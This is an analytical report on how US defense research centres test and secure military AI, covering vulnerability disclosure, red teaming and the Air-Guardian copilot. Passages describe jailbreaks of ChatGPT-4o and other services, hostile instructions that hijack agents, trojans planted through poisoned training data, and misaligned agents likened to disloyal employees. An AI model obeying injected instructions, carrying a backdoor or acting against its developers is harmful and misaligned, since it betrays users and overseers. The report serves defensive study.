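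In April 2025, CaTE published a guidebook for lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an entry in an independent research log, Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice wrote the guidebook, which gives recommendations for developing, testing, verifying and validating such weapons. It emphasizes both the system's trustworthiness and operators' trust in it. A program that follows the recommendations still has to produce the test results, as with the Pentagon's own guidebooks.

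CaTE may have influenced Pentagon guidance. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook includes calibrated trust among the areas developmental testers should examine to avoid costly changes later. It appeared two months before CaTE's guidebook, so any influence must have come from the center's earlier work.

### Evidence from use

When Maffey and colleagues introduced MLTE in 2023, they acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated it in practice. A year later, Brower-Sinning and colleagues reported that several teams in one unnamed organization had adopted it. The organization, which mostly builds computer vision and prediction models for systems in the field, adopted MLTE because many of its models were failing during integration, testing and operations. Developers and product owners said afterward that the process made data scientists think beyond accuracy, identified more of the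 relevant requirements and caught failures before production.

This is encouraging, since these people had a real problem and kept using the tool. But Brower-Sinning and colleagues don't report how many models failed before and after, though the organization presumably has those numbers. Teams that choose a new process also tend to think well of it, and they may have improved other things at the same time.

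The survey by Lewis and colleagues adds less than it first appears to. They invited practitioners from three organizations, one of them a "software-focused research institute" that could be the SEI. The 22 who completed the survey agreed that the quality model was relevant and valuable. When asked which properties they test, they gave 128 answers, of which about 19% concerned accuracy and similar measures. That is roughly one answer per person, while most other properties came up only once or twice. Lewis and colleagues take this as confirmation that testers concentrate on accuracy. However, the question was, in effect, what respondents "do (or should)" usually test, so the answers mix what they test with what they think they should test.

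Industry figures are not good evidence of progress either. Lewis and colleagues cite an estimate by Gartner, a research company, that about 40% of machine-learning prototypes reach production, while the SEI's 2021 figure implies that only 15% of AI projects did. The Gartner estimate leaves out the many projects that end before producing a prototype, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

The SEI's influence is easier to see in how the Pentagon buys software. O'Hearn and Smith (2026), in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness*, recount how the SEI and the Pentagon used pilot programs to develop the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of purchasing rules from 2020. Programs that use it must demonstrate a useful capability within a year of first committing money to development. In March 2025 Hegseth made it the preferred route for all software development. This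 shows that the SEI can get its ideas into binding policy, though the pathway is for software in general.

The SEI offers advice on buying AI. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, Novak (2021) collected technical, organizational and legal difficulties, many of which O'Hearn and Smith think still apply. Practitioners at an SEI workshop described difficulties in telling AI systems apart, according to the institute's *Artificial Intelligence Engineering*. Buyers who cannot tell them apart may choose the wrong kind. O'Hearn and Smith warn that language models, though good at writing and summarizing, are less reliable at retrieving facts. For soldiers who need to look up military doctrine, another type of system could be faster and more effective than a chatbot, though a chatbot may be the obvious choice.

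Schulker's planning assistant does almost exactly the job O'Hearn and Smith warn about. An ordinary search engine would not invent an answer, but it could still miss the amendment about the bridge, so a hazard analysis is necessary even with the right type of AI. O'Hearn and Smith also advise buyers to plan for monitoring and retraining. Finding enough people who are allowed to do this work may be hard when the data is classified.

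### Models that the Pentagon did not build

An objection to the SEI's practices is that they assume a developer who can act on what it and the program office agree. The SEI developed many of them for models that a team trains for one purpose, but the Pentagon now also buys frontier models from companies that train them for the whole market and replace them every few months. If such a model handles amendments badly, a program office usually cannot ask the company to retrain it. The office also cannot inspect all the training data, and a rule on how often to retrain has little effect if the vendor decides when the model changes.

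Lewis and colleagues argue that requirements come from the system around a model, so they exist even if someone else trained the model. Respondents to their survey considered 70% of the properties they named relevant to both traditional models and language models, and another seven more relevant to language models, including confabulation (making things up) and controllability.

This is convincing for writing requirements. With a frontier model, the second MLTE meeting becomes about which product to buy and what to build around it. But a property can apply to both kinds of model and still be much harder to test in one of them. For example, a program can time a language model's answer, but an expert may have to judge whether the answer is true.

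STPA works better for purchased models because it treats the model as one part of a larger system. Both constraints in the bridge example apply to the clerk and the testers, so the program could impose them without the vendor's help. In the Software Engineering Institute's podcast *What Could Possibly Go Wrong* (2025), Schulker and his colleague Matthew Walsh discuss using STPA on language models. According to the podcast notes, even a model running on an organization's own servers is vulnerable to hostile instructions left on the internet. In March 2026 the Software Engineering Institute (2026) presented slides on using wargames with a security version of STPA. Players acting as the enemy may well think of scenarios that the designers would miss.

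*Agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running programs and sending messages, are harder to analyze this way. An analyst can ask the four questions about each of the planning assistant's few control actions, but an agent that writes and runs its own code has no fixed list of actions. Analysts can create one by limiting the agent to approved tools, but this removes some of the reason for using an agent. The SEI's planning assistant offers little guidance here, because it only answers questions and an officer can check the answer before anyone acts on it. Outside the SEI, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the method to help the people responsible for an AI system's safe operation identify what could cause a loss of control.

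## The Software Engineering Institute's work on AI security

Engineers doing a hazard analysis look for ways a system could cause harm, while in security work they assume that somebody is trying to cause it. The SEI has coordinated the repair of security flaws in ordinary software since 1988, and in 2023 it extended the same method to AI. The method works well for the conventional software around a model but less well for the model itself, because a flaw there may be impossible to repair, several companies may share it, and experts may disagree about how serious it is.

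### How CERT handles a software flaw

In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, disrupted much of the early internet. Carnegie Mellon University counts the SEI's response among the institute's milestones. The SEI's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) dates from the same year. According to CERT/CC, its original charter made it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Its customers include the Pentagon and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the website where CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities.

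People who find flaws and companies that sell software often want different things. A finder who publishes immediately warns users but also tells attackers what to do, while a company that hears about the flaw privately may ignore it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise between them, and Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, wrote the SEI's manual for it. For a flaw in a photo viewer, it would work roughly like this:

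1. *Report.* A researcher discovers that a malicious image file can take over the viewer. The researcher tells the vendor or, if the vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC.
2. *Verify.* Analysts reproduce the fault, then work out which versions have it and how much damage it could do.
3. *Notify.* They tell the vendor privately. If the fault is in a shared component, they tell every vendor whose product contains it.
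4. *Fix.* The vendors write patches and agree on a release date, so that one company's patch does not reveal the flaw while other companies' customers are still exposed.
5. *Publish.* CERT/CC issues a vulnerability note that describes the flaw and the remedy. An identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

Disclosure is messier in practice, and after nearly three decades of this work, CERT/CC's staff concluded that many disputes about it have "no single right answer". Still, the procedure generally assumes that analysts can reproduce the fault, a vendor is responsible for it, and users can install a patch.

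### The AI Security Incident Response Team

The Software Engineering Institute's 2021 slides *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE identifiers. In 2023 the institute founded the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which began partial operations in August and full operations in October. Carnegie Mellon University announced the team that November in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, which invited people to report AI flaws through the web form that CERT/CC already used for software flaws.

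The team's leader, Lauren McIlvenny, and her colleague Gregory Touhill described the team's first months at a security conference in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* lists eight lessons from their talk. The most important is that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", which occur throughout a system and not only in its model. Other lessons are that complexity makes AI faults harder to diagnose, that tools for finding them are inadequate, and that AI developers need security training. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

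The magazine's account does not include the number of cases its lessons are based on. CERT/CC's public notes offer a partial check. From late January to late April 2025, CERT/CC published at least four notes on AI products. One concerned how PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, loads stored data. Another concerned PandasAI, a tool for querying data in plain language, which an attacker could trick into running any code. The other two concerned the behavior of language models.

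*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* covers far more cases. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* sorted about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 and classed 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. Two thirds of those were conventional flaws in the software used to build and run AI, and the remaining third were attacks on AI itself. (AI agents did the sorting, so the figures are approximate.)

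This supports McIlvenny and Touhill's main lesson, but a RAND report by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) seems to contradict it. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and finds most fundamentally different from software flaws. Both findings can be true if most kinds of vulnerability are new but most reports still concern the old kinds. People also tend to report what a reporting system was built to accept, so the low share of attacks on models in the CVE list is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

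### One jailbreak from report to disclosure

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. In November 2024 a researcher named Kuszmar found one in OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. According to SC Media, Kuszmar tried and failed to contact OpenAI directly, then reported the flaw through VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for coordinating disclosure. On 30 January 2025 CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), warning that an attacker could use the jailbreak to obtain illicit or dangerous content.

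The coordinator was useful in this case because it gave a finder who could not reach the vendor another place to report the problem. But two of the steps mean less for a model than for a photo viewer.

Verification is harder because a language model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. If a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts, an analyst who tries it three times has a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing only refusals and dismissing a genuine report. By the calculation used for IDA's roadmap, analysts checking a repair would need 299 independent failed attempts to claim with 95% confidence that the jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time. An attacker could still find a wording that the analysts had not tried.

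Publishing a note about a flaw also helps users less when the flaw is in an AI model. Users who read a note about a photo viewer can install a patch, but only the vendor can change a model that runs on its own computers. A note about such a model still puts pressure on the vendor and warns organizations that rely on the model's safety rules, but it also reaches people who want to break those rules.

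Flaws in military systems usually can't be made public. AISIRT concentrates on AI that defense and national security organizations use, so it would often have to report flaws privately to the program office and the contractor. Since the contractor would then face no threat of publicity, the Pentagon needs a contract that requires it to fix them.

### Flaws without a patch, an owner or an agreed score

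Programmers often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI have no known fix. These include its vulnerability to the altered images that IDA's roadmap warned about, a problem on which researchers have made little progress in more than a decade.

Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at the SEI, reply that ordinary computer systems have such flaws too. Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between networks on the internet is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Defenders block the specific attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other safeguards around the weak part. For AI, Sinha and colleagues recommend recording the general weakness separately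 from each specific form of it. For example, an entry for "Small changes can fool image recognizers" would stay open, but engineers could close a separate entry for a pattern that fools one drone's recognizer.

This is a sensible way to keep records, but a program manager should not take a list of closed entries as evidence that the recognizer is secure, because an attacker needs only one new pattern. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

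CERT/CC's note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services. Each company could adjust its own model, but none was responsible for the shared weakness. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* gives an example of what can go wrong. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

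Many companies have also not said whether they want such reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classed 16% of vendors as proactive because they specify which AI problems they accept reports about. Another 44% did not mention AI in their policies, and 39% rejected AI reports or had no way to receive them. Acceptance was only 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

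In July 2026 Carnegie Mellon University announced FLARE-AI, a website that the SEI helped develop. A person fills in one form about an AI flaw, and the site turns it into a standard report that it can send to vendors, government agencies or the SEI. Reports to the SEI go into VINCE, where CERT/CC and AISIRT review them and contact every company affected. AISIRT had already been accepting reports for almost three years, so the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* exaggerates when it says that no formal pathway existed before. FLARE-AI improves the process because a person who finds a flaw no longer has to know which companies share it.

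Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10, to help decide what to fix first. The base score depends on how easy the attack is and how much it damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under version 3.1, an easy jailbreak of an online model that requires only an ordinary account scores 6.5 if analysts consider it a serious loss of integrity and 4.3 if they consider it minor. It scores 0 if they decide that the computer system itself is unharmed, even if the model has explained how to make a weapon.

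*FLARE-AI* (2026) describes how the site converts a report's severity into these scores. The conversion saves work, but someone still has to decide what counts as damage.

Because of difficulties like these, some researchers want a separate process for AI. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue that machine-learning models need a specialized procedure that covers more than security flaws. They are right that a system for rating break-ins does little to help someone whose model works badly for one group of people. But a completely separate center could miss attacks that exploit weaknesses in both a model and its software. A single place to report all flaws, with different specialists and scores for different kinds, seems better than fully combining or fully separating the two processes, and FLARE-AI is a step in that direction.

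### What AI red teams can learn from older ones

A *red team* attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. An SEI review compared the published work of AI red teams and traditional cyber red teams. Sinha and colleagues use the comparison to argue that the two kinds of team should merge. Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* summarizes the review for practitioners.

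The review covered 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. No cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing on rules with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system for weak points, or exploiting its conventional software. Each community therefore left out part of the system that an attacker could use.

Sinha and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the easiest way in, whether or not it involves AI. An AI red team might spend weeks designing a camouflage pattern that fools a drone's recognition software, while an enemy with a stolen maintenance password could replace the software. A cyber team would look for the password problem but probably not the camouflage, and a merged team could look for both.

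They recommend three habits from cyber red-teaming: describing a specific attacker with realistic aims and resources, agreeing in writing on what the team may attack and who will hear about the results, and sharing well-maintained tools. The written agreement addresses a common complaint that AI companies' terms of use often don't protect researchers who test models in good faith.

People who favor separate teams reply that AI is changing quickly and that cybersecurity's procedures could impose the wrong structure on it. Sinha and colleagues answer that even if the technologies differ, attackers don't treat them separately. This is a good argument for testing the whole system together, but a weaker one for using cybersecurity's methods, because a cyber team's checklist has little to help it judge whether a chatbot is harming a user's mental health. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this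 by advising teams to consult psychologists, chemists and other specialists.

The evidence is also weaker than the numbers make it seem. A paper probably counted as AI red-teaming because it described an attack on an AI model, so it is not surprising that all 99 papers did. Professional red teams keep most of their results confidential, so their published papers may not represent what they do. The review shows a gap in the literature. To show that merged teams work better, researchers would have to plant flaws in a system, give merged and separate teams the same amount of time, and count the flaws each finds.

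Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had already warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that companies and regulators rely on AI red-teaming without agreeing on what it means. A buyer therefore learns little from a contractor's statement that it has red-teamed a product unless the contractor specifies the attacker, the parts of the system attacked and the time allowed.

### Testing language models on security work

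In 2024 the SEI and OpenAI published advice on how to evaluate a language model's cybersecurity ability. OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity* credits it to Gennari, Lau and Perl of the SEI, with contributions from Parish and Sastry of OpenAI, and counts 14 recommendations. The main argument is that knowing facts is not enough to make a model good at cybersecurity. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways to Evaluate Large Language Models* mentions a preliminary study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, did very well on a common exam for professional hackers.

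Doing a job is harder than passing an exam partly because a job has many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The SEI and OpenAI therefore recommended testing models on realistic tasks.

They also distinguished capability from risk, according to OODA Loop. A test can show that a model can write a working attack, but the risk depends on who has access to the model, what they want, and whether they could have managed without it. They also warned against drawing general conclusions from one model. That warning is especially relevant now because vendors have replaced the models tested in 2024.

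Doubts about whether models could do practical security work now look less justified. In July 2026 the organization that runs the CVE list held a forum on finding vulnerabilities with AI, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants were concerned that AI tools were increasing the number of reports and changing how people process them. This affects CERT/CC directly. If AI makes flaws easy to find but people still have to verify each report and persuade vendors to act, reports will accumulate at those steps.

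### Lists of model components, and agents

An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. By adding pictures to the training data, the attacker might teach a recognizer to label any tank that carries a certain symbol as a truck. The recognizer would still pass ordinary tests because the test pictures do not contain the symbol. Security researchers call a hidden response like this a *trojan*. The Software Engineering Institute's *Our Research* describes a method for detecting trojans in one common type of image network. The method won second place in a competition in May 2024. A competition is a fairer test than a developer's own demonstration, but success with image networks does not show that the method would work on a language model.

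Buyers can reduce this risk if they know where a model came from. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and an AI bill of materials also lists the components of a model. When the Army asked companies for tools to produce such lists in 2024, it wanted the lists to cover everything needed to build, train, validate and configure a model, according to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024).

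Suppose researchers find a trojan in a free model that many contractors adapt for their own products. If a command has complete lists for its 40 AI systems, it can search the lists and find within minutes that six of the systems contain the model. Without the lists, it has to ask every contractor. The lists would also help CERT/CC work out whom to notify about a shared flaw.

A list cannot show that a component is safe. It may include a digital fingerprint of each dataset, which reveals any later change. But if someone poisoned the data before the developer took the fingerprint, the poisoned data will still match it.

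Much of the public work on these lists comes from outside the SEI. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) recounts how volunteers and companies extended an international standard for software lists to cover datasets and training, but it does not test whether the standard prevents attacks. CISA and its G7 partners have since published minimum contents for AI lists, which CyberMaterial's *CISA Releases AI SBOM Guidance* describes as voluntary. According to CyberScoop, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* supports the lists but argues that they need more groundwork before organizations adopt them widely. A list for a frontier model will contain only what the vendor chooses to reveal or what the contract requires.

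Attackers can also exploit agents, because agents act on what they read. A hostile message in an inbox may contain instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's. In 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States and four allies issued guidance on agents. They strongly recommended restricting agents' access to sensitive data and critical systems, according to ASIS International's *Agentic AI Safety Guidance*. Sinha and colleagues similarly advise designing AI systems in general to stay secure even when the model fails. For example, if an agent has no means of sending files outside the network, a hostile message cannot make it leak them that way.

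### When nobody is attacking

AISIRT's definition of a vulnerability covers conventional software flaws, weaknesses that let an attacker deceive a model, and flaws that allow combined attacks. It therefore includes the main things an outsider might do to military AI, such as tampering with it, poisoning its data, stealing it or misusing it. It does not cover a recognizer that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in heavy rain, unless an enemy can exploit the mistake, or a commander who uses a secure, accurate system to attack the wrong people.

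The threat may also come from the model itself. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged growing concern about *misaligned* systems, which act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. In September 2025, before the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, they judged that such systems seemed to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. They noted that, unlike in the usual security problem, the software is the adversary, and compared this to the threat from a disloyal employee.

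The comparison is useful because the measures organizations use to protect themselves against employees can restrain an agent too. These include limiting what each one can access, keeping records and requiring a second person to approve dangerous actions. But CERT's method starts when someone notices a flaw and reports it. If an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own network, the developer may be the only one able to notice, and it may have reasons not to report the misbehavior.

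## Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force's AI Accelerator at MIT

Security teams can contain many of a model's weaknesses, but removing them takes research. MIT Lincoln Laboratory does some of this research in the AI Accelerator, a program it shares with the MIT campus and the Department of the Air Force. The Accelerator's researchers publish papers and datasets, so outsiders can check their work more easily than most work on military AI. The Accelerator's Air-Guardian system, a copilot that tracks where the pilot is looking, halved the collision rate of untrained people in a simulator. But Air-Guardian is an early prototype, and its published experiments came from the campus, not the laboratory.

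### How the Accelerator works

The Air Force and MIT set up the AI Accelerator in 2019 under a cooperative agreement. Friedman reported in *MIT, Air Force Launch AI Accelerator* that the Air Force planned to invest $15 million a year, which is about 1% of what Lincoln Laboratory spent on research and development in fiscal 2024.

The AI Accelerator, formally the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, says that ten projects with 15 workstreams began in January 2020. Split evenly, the planned funding would have given each workstream $1 million a year. More than 20 projects have started since the first call for proposals.

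The Air Force and MIT chose the accelerator's research topics together, whereas the Air Force usually advertises topics and researchers apply for grants. The Air Force also put its own people on the research teams. Twelve active-duty troops and four reservists were each working on one or two projects in late 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* (2021). They wrote some of the code and explained how a pilot or other operator would use the technology. Three of the reservists ran AI companies in civilian life.

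This arrangement should help researchers discover early when an idea won't work in a cockpit. Testers elsewhere in the Air Force still have to provide an independent check, because the officers who help build a system are poorly placed to judge it.

The Accelerator also trains some of those testers. *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a two-week AI workshop it held in August 2025 for 40 students, pilots and technicians from the Air Force Test Pilot School. Officials who buy equipment for the Air Force and Space Force can spend four months at the Accelerator as fellows, and an early group worked on a guide to buying machine learning. These efforts may be among the program's more useful, since the Pentagon's testing office has said it needs more people with such skills.

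### What the laboratory does and what the campus does

The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator describes 15 projects on its research page. A campus researcher heads each one, and 14 also have a lead from Lincoln Laboratory. The laboratory's leads work on subjects including weather forecasting, radio interference, satellite tracking and language models.

The project list does not show who did the work on each project. *Accelerating Fielding of Artificial Intelligence Programs with the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Foy, 2024) reports that Lincoln staff work closely with campus and government scientists on the project that tracks activity in space. The project that produced Air-Guardian also has a Lincoln lead, but the main Air-Guardian paper has eight authors, all of whom worked at the campus's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

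Outside the Accelerator, Lincoln Laboratory also works on AI for aircraft. DVIDS (2024), the Pentagon's media service, lists the laboratory as an academic partner in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the program that conducted AI-controlled flights of the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16.

### How Air-Guardian decides to take over

*Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes Air-Guardian, a system designed for pilots who have too much to look at. Most automatic safety systems take over when an aircraft gets close to a dangerous state, but Air-Guardian does so when the pilot seems to be looking at the wrong thing, which might give it more time to act.

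An eye tracker measures where the pilot is looking, while a neural network receives the same view and computes how it would fly the aircraft. An algorithm called VisualBackProp then estimates which pixels influenced the network most. For each pixel, it multiplies the activities along each path from that pixel through the network, then adds the products. If one path has activities of 0.5 and 0.8 and another has 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The pixel's estimated influence is proportional to this sum times the pixel's brightness. The estimates for all the pixels form a salience map of the kind discussed in IDA's roadmap.

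Air-Guardian reduces the map to a single point, its weighted center:

center = Σ(weight × position) / Σ(weight)

Suppose a view is 200 pixels wide. The network gives a weight of 0.9 to a waypoint at pixel 150 and 0.1 to a rock at pixel 50, so the center is at pixel 140. A pilot who looks at pixel 145 is 5 pixels away and keeps control. A pilot who looks at pixel 40 is 100 pixels away, and if the threshold is 40 pixels, the guardian takes over. (The formula in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended rule clear.)

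Once the guardian intervenes, a second calculation chooses the command *u*. It plans a few steps ahead and minimizes a weighted sum of *u*'s distances from the pilot's command and the guardian's. It can also exclude commands that would lead to states the designers have marked as unsafe. If the pilot steers 10 degrees left, the guardian steers 20 degrees right and the guardian's weight is four times the pilot's, a least-squares version gives (−10 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 14 degrees right. In Air-Guardian's simulator tests, however, the guardian had full control when it was on and none when it was off, so the two commands were not blended.

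Using a single point works poorly if the network gives the waypoint and the rock equal weight, because the center then falls at pixel 100, where there may be nothing. A pilot who looks straight at either object is then 50 pixels from the center and loses control. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose maps tend to highlight only the goal, and they acknowledge that other networks would need a more complicated rule.

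### The simulator and drone tests

Six people without training in the task flew a simulated airplane through a canyon with a joystick. They earned points for reaching waypoints and far fewer for staying in the air. The guardian had learned by imitating two hours of expert flying. Each person flew ten rounds with it and ten without.

The collision rate over a fixed distance was 46% without the guardian and 23% with it. The average score rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Yin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0004 for the difference in collisions, probably calculated by treating every flight as independent. Ten flights by the same beginner are not independent, because some people are worse at the game than others. If each person counts as one result and all six did better with the guardian, a sign test gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03.

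The guardian therefore probably helped these beginners, but it is less clear that tracking their eyes did. The study compared beginners flying alone with beginners who sometimes handed over control to a network trained on experts. A guardian that took over at random for the same share of the flight might also have prevented collisions. Yin and colleagues could have tested this, and could also have let the guardian fly alone. If it had crashed less than 23% of the time, returning control to the beginner would have made the flights more dangerous.

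In the second test, six people flew a small four-rotor drone toward a red camping chair, making 48 flights with the guardian and 48 without. With the guardian, the drone's highest speed was 29% lower on average, and its greatest distance from the straight line to the chair was 17% smaller. Yin and colleagues take both as signs of a lower risk of collision. The difference in speed was highly statistically significant, but the difference in distance was borderline (p = 0.05).

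The drone flights are also weaker evidence for eye tracking than the simulator flights. For the main results, Yin and colleagues appear to have replaced the pilot's gaze with the salience map of a network trained to imitate one pilot. This map can predict where a pilot would normally look, but it cannot show whether the person flying the drone is distracted. They also flew the drone with an eye tracker, but reported those tests in the supplementary material.

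MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* calls the results "field tests" and does not mention that the aircraft was a quadrotor. It says Air-Guardian "heralds a new age of safer skies" and could one day be used in drones. A reader could easily conclude that the system had already helped a pilot in a cockpit.

### When the pilot and the network disagree

When the pilot and the network look at different things, Air-Guardian treats the pilot as mistaken, though the network could be wrong instead. This was reasonable for beginners, whom Yin and colleagues chose partly because the guardian was no better than a professional. But a fighter pilot might look away from the waypoint because an enemy aircraft has appeared, and a guardian not trained on enemy aircraft could take control just when the pilot needs to respond.

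The opposite failure can occur when a pilot looks directly at a cliff but misjudges the distance and flies into it. Because the pilot's attention matches the guardian's, the guardian does not check the pilot's command. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot fully guarantee safety, and suggest adding limits on what the aircraft may do. In a system whose only sensor is a camera, another network would have to estimate where those limits are.

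They also argue mathematically that the aircraft stays in safe states. Their first assumption is that the guardian's commands never take the aircraft from a safe state to an unsafe one, which is most of what a tester would want to establish.

A separate project shows what a firmer guarantee requires. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a runtime assurance system that does not consider the pilot's attention at all. It needs a model of the aircraft, a limit such as a minimum altitude, and a backup maneuver. It repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began the backup maneuver now:

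margin = the smallest distance from the limit at any time during the maneuver

The maneuver must also end in a condition that the aircraft can safely hold, such as level flight.

For example, an aircraft might be at 1,500 meters, descending at 100 meters per second, with a minimum altitude of 1,000 meters. Pulling up slows the descent by 20 meters per second every second, so the aircraft would lose another 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 meters. Its lowest point would be 1,250 meters, which leaves a margin of 250 meters. If the pilot keeps diving for two more seconds, the margin falls to 50 meters. The pilot notices nothing far from the limit, but as the margin shrinks, the system gradually mixes more of the backup maneuver into the pilot's command, until the maneuver replaces the command entirely.

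Singletary and colleagues tested this on VISTA, the same modified F-16 that ACE used, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration and the permitted area, and the system prevented it every time. These flights are much stronger evidence than the Air-Guardian tests because they used a full-size aircraft and a pilot who was trying to make the system fail. But like other runtime assurance, the system only enforces limits that someone has written down, while Air-Guardian is meant to detect dangers that nobody has specified.

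Air-Guardian could work alongside a hard limit on altitude, which would protect the aircraft from mistakes by the guardian as well as the pilot. Yin and colleagues do not want it to replace other safety systems. For now, it might be more useful as a warning than as a second pilot, since a false alarm does less harm than a wrong takeover. As a copilot, it also needs a clearer display. According to MIT News, feedback suggested that an indicator such as a bar would make it more obvious when the guardian is in control.

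### Robust and interpretable models

Air-Guardian depends on a map that shows what its network relies on, so the choice of network matters. Yin and colleagues used a *closed-form continuous-depth* network, or CfC. Most networks for sequences of images update their memory by the same procedure at every step. A CfC includes time explicitly. In simplified form, its output is

z = s × g + (1 − s) × h, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(f × t))

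Here *t* is time, and the network calculates *f*, *g* and *h* from the current image and its memory. At the start, *s* is 0.5 and the output is an even mix of *g* and *h*. If *f* is 1, *s* falls to 0.12 after two units of time, and the output is 88% *h*. A larger *f* makes this change faster, so the network can learn to react quickly in some situations and slowly in others.

Yin and colleagues trained a CfC and a long short-term memory network, an older and very common design, on the same data. In their example, the CfC's map has a distinct bright spot on the waypoint, while the older network's map is more diffuse. They conclude that the CfC makes the guardian more robust, but one example is weak evidence for this. A better test would count how often the brightest spot falls on the waypoint across thousands of images, including some with fog or misleading objects.

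A clear map can show that a waypoint influenced the steering, but not whether the network recognized it as a waypoint or would recognize it from another angle.

They relied on varied data for the drone as well. About 100 expert flights through woods in different seasons gave the network backgrounds of green leaves, dead leaves and snow. They created artificial sequences so that it could learn to recover after leaving the route. Varied data is a practical way to avoid building a recognizer that works only in summer, but it helps only with variations the engineers thought to include.

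The Air Force's list of Accelerator projects includes one called Trustworthy AI, and two current projects have similar aims. In one, Julie Shah's group on the MIT campus wants people and machines to refine the machine's explanations together until each can anticipate what the other will do, and it plans to test whether this method works. Shah's is the only current project without a listed Lincoln lead.

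Lincoln Laboratory has a larger part in the second project, on language models, and Paul Gibby is the laboratory's lead. According to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, the project aims to create models that are truthful and "cannot be attacked or leak sensitive information". The goal is admirable, but the project may not achieve it, because many of AI's weaknesses still have no known fix.

The same team is building a more modest tool, a set of questions and answers about maps for testing models that can read images. Lincoln's MAITE test library is poorly suited to scoring free-text answers. The map questions could help with this, because a question such as "Which road crosses the river north of the town?" usually has one right answer that a program can check. A good score would not show that a model can plan a route, which takes many such judgments in a row.

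### Weather data and other public challenges

The Accelerator also tries to get outsiders to work on the Air Force's problems by publishing data. The Earth Intelligence Engine, its project on Earth and space weather, prepares datasets that researchers can use to train and compare forecasting models. Dava Newman leads the project on the MIT campus, and Matthew Weiss leads it at Lincoln Laboratory.

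Weather data is a good choice for a shared dataset. Satellites and radars record at different times and levels of detail, so somebody has to align their images before a model can learn from them, and one team can do this for everyone. If all the teams also test their models on the same withheld storms, they can compare their scores fairly.

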